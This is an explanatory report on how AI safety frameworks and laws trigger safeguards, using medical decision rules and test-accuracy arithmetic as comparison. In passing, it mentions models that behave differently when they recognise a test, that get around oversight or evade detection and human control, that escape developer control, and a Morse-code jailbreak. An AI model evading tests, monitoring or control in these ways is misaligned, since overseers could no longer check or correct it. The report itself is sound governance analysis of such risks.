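# Counting Rules and Calibrated Risk Models as Triggers for AI Safeguards

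## What are counting rules and calibrated models, and what must a safeguard trigger do?

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, test each new model for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model answers most questions about growing pathogens correctly and finds software flaws that human experts had missed. The company must then decide whether these results call for stronger safeguards, such as tighter filters on what users can get from the model, better protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, or a delay in release. Such safeguards cost money and hinder useful work, so a developer will not want them on every model. A trigger is the rule that determines when they are required. Lawmakers also need a trigger if they want to require safeguards for only some models.

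A counting rule is a trigger that acts when a case meets at least *k* of *n* yes-or-no criteria, or items. "Any of these" is a counting rule with *k* = 1, and "all of these" is one with *k* = *n*. The alternative is to estimate the probability of the bad outcome, or the expected harm, and act when the estimate passes a limit. This works only if the estimates are sound. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so that the event occurs in about 10 of every 100 cases given a 10% probability. Doctors have used both kinds of trigger on very large numbers of patients.

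### An ankle and a heart

The Ottawa ankle rules are a counting rule with three items. A doctor orders an X-ray if at least one applies: the patient has pain or tenderness around the bony knob on the inner side of the ankle, has pain or tenderness around the one on the outer side, or could not put weight on the foot just after the injury and still cannot for four steps in the emergency department. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults. The rule caught 91% of the fractures but spared only 25% of patients without a fracture from an X-ray. In individual studies, it caught between 59% and 100% of fractures.

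The other example is heart disease. American doctors enter measurements such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol into a set of equations called PREVENT, which gives a percentage chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a 2026 summary for the American Heart Association, lists the guideline's thresholds. Between 3% and 5%, the doctor and patient discuss whether to use a cholesterol-lowering drug. The guideline recommends the drug at 5% and high-intensity treatment at 10%.

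A model that only gives a probability needs a cut-off before it can serve as a trigger. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) make this point about guiding decisions in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, and distinguish such models from rules that direct an action. The cut-off also has to be set for the particular model. PREVENT gives estimates about 40–50% lower than the equations it replaced, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a pocket edition of the guideline. A 3% limit on the new equations therefore picks out about as many American adults as a 5% limit did on the old ones. Keeping the 5% limit would have excluded a large group of people from consideration even though their heart health had not changed.

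### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Suppose a regulator could look back over 1,000 AI models and know for certain which had been dangerous. The numbers here are invented.

| | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger acted | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Trigger did not act | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the trigger flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The other five are misses. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the trigger does not flag, here 760 of 950, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-alarm rate.

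A developer whose model has just set off the trigger wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. This is the positive predictive value, which in the table is 45 of 235, or 19%. About four in five alarms are false, even though the trigger does fairly well on both earlier measures, because the base rate, the share of all models that are dangerous, is only 5%. If the base rate fell to 1%, the same trigger would catch 9 dangerous models and raise 198 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 4%. At a base rate of 50%, it would rise to 82%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared models that are harmless, is 760 of 765, or just over 99%.

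Sharifi Razavi, Seiri and Farrokhi (2026) do the same calculation for ankles in *Revisiting the Diagnostic Accuracy of Ottawa Ankle Rules for Ankle Fractures*, using 43 studies and 16,503 patients. If the chance of fracture is 20% before the rule is applied, a positive result raises it only to 29%. They report that a negative result lowers it to about 1%, though their own pooled likelihood ratio implies closer to 3%. With either figure, the rule is good at ruling out a fracture but poor at confirming one.

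The table records only whether the trigger acted, whereas a risk model assigns a probability to every case. The model can perform well in one respect and badly in another. Discrimination is how well it ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Treating the table's two rows as a high and a low score, and counting ties as half, gives a discrimination of 0.85.

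Calibration is separate from discrimination. If the risk model gave 19% to each of the 235 cases in the upper row and 0.7% to each of the 765 in the lower, its probabilities would match the actual rates. If it gave 60% and 20% instead, the ranking would be the same and discrimination would still be 0.85. But those probabilities imply about 294 dangerous models when there are only 50, and a trigger set to act at 10% would go off for all 1,000.

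Real models can rank patients well and still misstate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British heart-risk models, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, on 2 million patients. They ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the Framingham version, but the Framingham version overstated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110.

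### If-then commitments and tripwires

The idea of a trigger for AI safeguards developed in voluntary company policies. In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that a developer state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic wrote such a policy the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks.

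Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, gave it a general form in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. An if-then commitment, a phrase he credits to another paper, is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Capability X is the tripwire. Company frameworks have their own names for it, but the general term is capability threshold, which means a described level of AI ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

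Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. This capability threshold already includes a probability, the attacker's chance of success, but it doesn't cover how likely anyone is to try. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit stated as a probability or amount of harm.

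Where should the tripwires go? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria three months later:

- The capability must connect to a plausible threat.
- Cutting the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards, since a developer can simply adopt the easy ones at once.
- Without those safeguards the potential damage must be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.
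- The description must be clear enough to guide the design of tests.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The third criterion rests on a comparison of expected harms. Karnofsky writes that, in principle, the reduction in expected damage should outweigh the safeguards' downsides, including delays to beneficial uses. The action probability is the probability above which it does. A risk model uses the same reasoning, but Karnofsky applies it only once, roughly, when choosing the tripwire. After that, the developer checks only for the ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold leaves both to the judgement of whoever set it.

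Checking for the ability is also hard. The ideal experiment would give untrained volunteers an AI adviser and see whether they managed to build the weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers instead use proxy tests, which stand in for a dangerous capability they cannot test directly. Some are laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but most are much easier, such as written questions on biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may still be far from it, so the easy test works rather like the ankle rule. Karnofsky's remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that is practical to run. If a model passes that too, the developer has no practical way to show that it lacks the capability and should act as though it has it.

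### What to ask of a trigger

When the harm is a catastrophe, sensitivity matters most, meaning that a trigger should miss few dangerous models. But a trigger that always acts misses none, so false alarms must also stay tolerable. A false alarm from the ankle rule leads to an unnecessary X-ray, while one from an AI trigger may delay a product for months or block biologists from ordinary work.

A trigger must also act early enough for safeguards to be ready, because strong protection against the theft of model weights can take years to build and developers cannot test a model continuously while it trains. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the current practice of leaving a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, between the test result that starts the response and the dangerous capability. That test result is an early warning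 threshold. Setting it early causes false alarms, because some models that cross it will not have the dangerous capability.

Resistance to gaming matters because the party that runs the tests usually pays for the safeguards. Gaming means changing what a trigger measures, or how it is measured, without changing the danger, and it can happen without bad faith. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, reports that one reason given for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy was that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, since crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

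The last property is that outsiders can verify the result. A second doctor can press the same ankle, and anyone can put a patient's numbers into a published equation. An outside auditor with access to an AI model can rerun a test used as an item in a counting rule. A probability of catastrophe based on expert guesses is harder to audit, because the auditor can dispute the guesses but has no test to rerun. Karnofsky expects the long-run success of if-then commitments to depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation.

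### How far the medical comparison goes

The comparison is strong in the structure of the problem. In both fields, someone must choose a burdensome response to a condition they can't observe directly, using indirect signs, before harm occurs. The arithmetic of the two-by-two table is the same for fractures and AI models, and overstated probabilities lead to unnecessary action in the same way.

AI developers have little evidence for checking triggers against outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise check of calibration, and add that with little data it can be reasonable to build no model at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and their releases might eventually supply 200 harmless cases. But there is no recorded AI catastrophe of the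 kind these triggers are meant to prevent, so nobody can calculate a trigger's sensitivity from outcomes. Triggers that work would also prevent the catastrophes needed for that calculation. Medicine addresses this problem with randomised trials, which is how the guideline could justify treating heart risks as low as 3%. AI developers can't run an equivalent trial, because it would mean withholding safeguards from a random half of dangerous models.

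An X-ray also settles most doubts about an ankle within the hour, but AI has no equivalent test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the model's release.

AI models also change quickly. Van Calster and colleagues recommend continued monitoring because patient populations drift over years. Anthropic (2026) reports that its studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

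An AI model may also react to the test. It can fail under one prompt and succeed under another, or pass because it has memorised similar tasks from its training data. A model that recognises a test could also answer differently from how it would answer a user. A weaker form of this problem may have occurred in one of the ankle studies, which covered only military patients. Gomes and colleagues suspect that the way soldiers reported their symptoms may have affected the results, since they had training to return to. But their reports could not change how the bone looked on the X-ray.

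## What triggers safeguards in today's frontier AI frameworks and laws?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework of if-then commitments for their most capable models. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second, from April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

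In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. As of 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. Between those dates it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that release still applies the Preparedness Framework.

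### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI chooses which dangers to track with an "all of" counting rule, which excludes any capability that fails even one of five criteria: it has a plausible path to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, the harm would be severe, existing tools could not already produce the same result, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower list for further research, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

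Each of the three areas has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens an unprecedented one. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

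The other two companies have similar thresholds. Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google asks whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In Karnofsky's worked example, this kind of help gives the attacker a 10% chance of success. None of the three companies gives such a figure, so much depends on how their staff interpret "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe".

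Google's wording is the closest to a risk threshold. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so in principle someone could calculate it and compare it with a limit. But Google publishes neither a limit nor a method of calculation. It sets its thresholds, called critical capability levels, by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and listing the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of severe. One of these concerns a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

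Several thresholds contain a small counting rule. For example, OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. This is a counting rule with *n* = 2 and *k* = 1; the ankle rules have *n* = 3 and *k* = 1.

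The items are much harder to answer, though. A doctor can watch whether a patient manages four steps, but assessors have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how new a strategy must be to count as "novel". Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had met the condition.

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research contain more numbers. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a speed-up, sustained for several months, in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. No one could confirm it until the company had worked at five times the 2024 pace for months, so it comes late as a trigger for preparing safeguards.

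Anthropic's version has the most elaborate logic of any threshold in the three frameworks. A model crosses it in one of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.
- AI progress doubles its pace, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

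Doubling here means one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms used to grow ninefold in a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations. The pace can be measured at least roughly, but deciding whether AI caused it takes judgement, since more staff or more computing power could also explain a doubling. Anthropic revised this definition twice between April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

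### What the tests contribute

OpenAI tests models in two stages. Every model its framework covers goes through automated proxy tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it uses "deep dives", such as human experts trying to draw out the dangerous ability, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators.

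For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. They also check whether the model can use outside tools, such as to order materials over the internet. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available settings and supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to obtain the same setup. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

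*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the cybersecurity tests behind the Astra rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Experts then led tests against a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and in both the model found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra could do this across "many" well-protected systems. That may well be right, but OpenAI was using its judgement to generalise from two systems.

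OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. The framework sets no target for either and reports no measured values. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet its legal duties, acknowledges that some tests, like the ankle rules, can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't confirm that it has. OpenAI therefore treats some models as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra in August 2026, several weeks before the firm finding, as it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

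Applying safeguards whenever danger is still possible catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how well the company can rule out danger, and as models improve, fewer of them will fail the easy tests, which is one way to rule it out.

Google builds its assessment on "early warning evaluations" of specific threat scenarios. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. An alert may rest on test results, expert opinion or other information, so the threshold need not be a fixed score. Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It fully assesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. This is an "all of" rule with two items, the second of which is Google's opinion.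 For AI research, Google also looks at how much its own work has sped up, because it thinks no outsider is likely to try harder than Google does to automate such research.

Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance. Its first policy, from 2023, specified evaluations and a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped both in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also thought the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The ExploitBench result supports part of this argument, since a test on which a model scores 100% can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

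Instead of fixed tests, Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. The company acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. Outsiders can see when a model has passed a fixed score, even if the score is slightly wrong, but to check an argument they also have to judge its reasoning, often without the confidential evidence behind it.

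### Who makes the finding

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. Its finding reflects what the framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't determine the finding by itself. The group then recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision.

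Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on low marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, although it mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews.

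Outsiders mostly comment after the fact or on request, and no outside evaluator can declare a threshold crossed at any of the three companies. Anthropic must obtain an external review of its risk assessment if the assessment covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI invites outside evaluators when it thinks a case warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

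### What a finding leads to

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High for biology or cybersecurity needs security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. If the High rating is for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

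The Safety Advisory Group must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no probability that would count as sufficient. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own protection stronger than the competitor's.

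Google responds to an alert by examining how close the model is to the critical level and drawing up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold instead. Before general release, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends how strongly to protect the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level 2 with additions. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

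Google first considers probability in the safety case, where safeguards count as adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm from the release to an acceptable level. Google weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried similar misuse, and what other public models can already do. A risk model would use the same inputs, but Google estimates some of them by expert opinion, doesn't publish a formula for combining them, and concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Google doesn't make a safety case for a model below every listed level, because it deems the risk acceptable without further analysis. The risk assessment therefore can't catch a dangerous model that the capability assessment missed.

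Anthropic has changed the consequences of a finding more than the other two have. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept the basic structure of levels and required safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

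The two sets differ greatly for the most capable models. For a model that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer show that even attackers backed by a leading state would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep complete logs of its critical AI development work, test the model's behaviour systematically, and publish reports on all of these.

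Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while the others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument about what a pause would achieve, but the change weakens the trigger. The original if-then commitment applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic now firmly promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with one can make a strong case for their own safety. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but does not commit to one.

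Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier reports described. For each threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If its argument relies on marginal risk, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'.

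In a Risk Report, Anthropic considers whether the danger is great enough to outweigh the downsides of acting. An action probability serves the same purpose in a calibrated model. But the policy does not require Anthropic to give the danger as a probability, so nobody could later check its estimates for calibration.

### Counts, judgements and risk estimates

| Element | What kind of trigger it is |
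|---|---|
| OpenAI: five criteria for tracking a danger | Count ("all of"), with experts judging the items |
| OpenAI: indicative test scores | Fixed cut-offs that inform the finding |
| OpenAI: High and Critical levels | Described abilities judged by experts, some joined by "or" |
| OpenAI: are the safeguards sufficient? | Judgement of risk without a number |
| Google: alert thresholds | Test scores, expert opinion or both |
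| Google: critical and tracked levels | Described abilities, mostly tied to unquantified harm |
| Google: is the remaining risk acceptable? | Judgement of risk without a number |
| Anthropic: automated research | Described ability, or a measured pace plus a judgement about its cause |
| Anthropic: other capability thresholds | Described abilities judged by experts |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Argument weighing risk against benefit |

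The evidence supports the hypothesis that these frameworks are mostly expert judgement informed by test batteries. Counting rules appear in all three, but they combine a few broad conditions, and someone has to decide whether the model meets each one. None of the frameworks triggers safeguards when a model passes, say, six of ten tests, and none states a probability of catastrophe above which a company must act. OpenAI's indicative scores come closest to a purely mechanical trigger, but the advisory group can still decide that a high score doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

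An expert panel can notice problems that a fixed count would miss, such as a broken test or a model that failed only because of a badly written prompt. But panel members may disagree, or change their standards from one model to the next. Doctors test for this by giving the same cases to several examiners who can't see each other's answers. The three frameworks don't require such a test, so they provide no measure of how often two competent panels would reach the same finding.

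### Triggers in law

According to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws also set cut-offs based on computing power, a kind of trigger the companies avoid. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's cut-off for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

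A compute cut-off is a counting rule with one item. A developer can work out whether a model will cross it before training ends, and an auditor can check the answer against records without judging what the model can do. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger, so a cut-off could miss a dangerous small model trained with better methods or catch a harmless large one. The EU allows for both errors. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the cut-off, and the European Commission can designate a model below it after considering criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act does not set a minimum number, *k*, of these criteria that a model must meet, so the list guides the Commission's judgement rather than serving as a counting rule.

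Crossing a compute cut-off mainly requires developers to assess and report risk. Developers still largely decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition specifies the amount of harm, but "foreseeable and material" leaves open the probability that a risk threshold also needs.

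Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice, under which they define risk tiers by what a model can do and explain when they would accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's governance framework addresses both the Code and the California law. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the middle tier for loss of control matches an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test. In the top tier, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation of the public and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

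OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm in the three areas that have tiers, but it describes the results in terms of what a model can do and publishes no probabilities. When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, it considers the scale and likelihood of harm, the strength of its safeguards, and a safety margin whose size it does not specify.

The tiers can also be used to test whether the legal definition of harm affects the trigger. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal definition starts at 50 people or $1 billion, so its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower. If OpenAI had derived its ability levels from a limit on harm, the lower limit should have produced lower levels. Yet for biological weapons, the middle and top tiers repeat the voluntary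 framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word. The only tier below them is for models that add little to public sources or give experts only minor help. The same ability could lead to attacks of either size, but smaller attacks usually take less skill, and Google added its tracked levels for smaller harms.

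## How does the required count trade missed dangers against false alarms?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might learn that a model has passed three of five tests for a dangerous ability and have to decide whether that is enough to trigger safeguards. A counting rule sets the required number of passes, *k*, in advance. A lower *k* catches more of the dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught depends on how accurate the tests are and whether they are wrong about the same models.

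### Five independent tests

Suppose that dangerous models have an 80% chance of passing each of five tests, and harmless models a 20% chance. A pass is bad news here, since it means the model showed the ability. Suppose too that the tests are independent: among dangerous models, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass another, and the same holds among harmless models. If a model passes each of *n* such tests with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives its chance of passing at least *k*:

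P(at least *k* passes) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* tests out of *n*. There are ten ways to pick three tests out of five, so a dangerous model passes exactly three with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.48%. Adding 40.96% for exactly four and 32.77% for all five gives a 94.2% chance of at least three. The table repeats this calculation for every cut-off and applies the results to 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

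| Passes needed | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Dangerous models missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five | 99.97% | 67.2% | 0.02 | 639 |
| At least two | 99.3% | 26.3% | 0.3 | 250 |
| At least three | 94.2% | 5.8% | 2.9 | 55 |
| At least four | 73.7% | 0.7% | 13.1 | 6 |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.03% | 33.6 | 0.3 |

Each step up the table adds more false alarms per extra dangerous model caught than the one before. Lowering the required count from four passes to three catches about ten more dangerous models and adds 49 false alarms, or roughly five per catch. The step from three to two adds 76 per catch, and the last step, to "any of five", adds more than 1,200. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on the action probability. If a miss could mean a catastrophe, it might be reasonable to delay 76 products to catch one more dangerous model, but perhaps not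 1,200.

The middle row also shows the benefit of running several tests. A single test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the "at least three" rule is far better on both. The number of passes has a discrimination of 0.98, against 0.80 for a single test. The choice of *k* doesn't change the 0.98, because it only sets the balance between missed dangers and false alarms.

More independent tests help further if *k* rises with them. "At least five of ten" catches 99.4% of dangerous models with 3.3% false alarms. If *k* stays at one, every added test is another chance for a false alarm, and "any of ten" goes off for 89% of harmless models. Under an "all of" rule, each added requirement is another chance to miss a danger. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five of the company's criteria. If its staff recognised each criterion 90% of the time when it held, and their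 mistakes were independent, a danger that met all five would be tracked only 59% of the time.

### Tests that go wrong together

Now suppose that all five tests measure the same thing, so a model that passes one passes them all. Every cut-off from "any of five" to "all five" then gives 80% sensitivity and a 20% false alarm rate. The five tests provide no more information than one, and a sixth of the same kind would add nothing.

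Real sets of tests probably fall in between. Suppose that for half of all models the five tests share a single result, and that for the other half they are independent. "At least three" then catches 87% of dangerous models with 13% false alarms. "Any of five" catches 90% with 44% false alarms, so it misses one dangerous model in ten. The binomial formula, which assumes that the tests are always independent, predicts one in 3,000. The formula understates misses most for "any of five", the rule a cautious developer might choose to have several chances to notice a danger.

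Statisticians can roughly express the loss as an equivalent number of independent tests. If *r* is the correlation between any two tests among equally dangerous models, the average score on *n* tests is as precise as the average on *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In the half-and-half case *r* is 0.5, so five tests are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more tests can't raise that number above two.

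Scores on different AI benchmarks can rise or fall together for several reasons. A model that is good at reading long questions and reasoning through them will tend to do well on written tests of virology, chemistry and laboratory procedure, whether or not it could guide a novice through real work. Leaked answers may also raise its scores on several public benchmarks at once. Scores can also be too low on several tests at once, because the same staff often run all the tests with the same prompts and supporting software. If that set-up fails to bring out an ability, the model may fail every test.

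Test results should correlate somewhat across all models, because dangerous models should pass more tests than harmless ones. Overlap between tests is a problem when their results still correlate among equally dangerous models. A developer can check for this among models it is confident are harmless, but it can't check whether its tests would miss the same dangerous models unless it has known examples. It can still choose tests that would fail for different reasons, such as a written exam, a laboratory study with volunteers, and an attack on a real system.

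### Ankles and necks

The Ottawa ankle rules call for an X-ray if any one item applies, and their results resemble the top row of the table. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) pooled 27 studies, some of which covered similar rules for the middle of the foot. The rules missed a fracture in 47 of 15,581 patients. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 96.4% to 99.6% depending on the group of studies. Specificity was modest, ranging from 10% in one study to 79% in another.

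Since hospitals were X-raying nearly every sprained ankle and finding fractures in fewer than 15%, even a modest specificity was useful. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the rules would prevent 30–40% of unnecessary X-rays. They suspected that results varied because of differences in staff skill, in how firmly doctors pressed, and in how readily patients expressed pain, which could lead to misses in stoical patients and false alarms in expressive ones. Gomes and colleagues later found a pooled sensitivity of 91%, well below the earlier range, apparently because three of their 15 studies pulled it down.

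Bachmann and colleagues also asked who should choose the balance. They imagined a version of the rule with 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity that gave the best value for money. Doctors might refuse to use it, because a missed fracture can lead to a lawsuit or damage their reputation, while a health insurer would also care about the cost of the extra X-rays. An AI developer is closer to the insurer's position and may be more tempted to accept misses, because it bears the burden of false alarms itself while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people.

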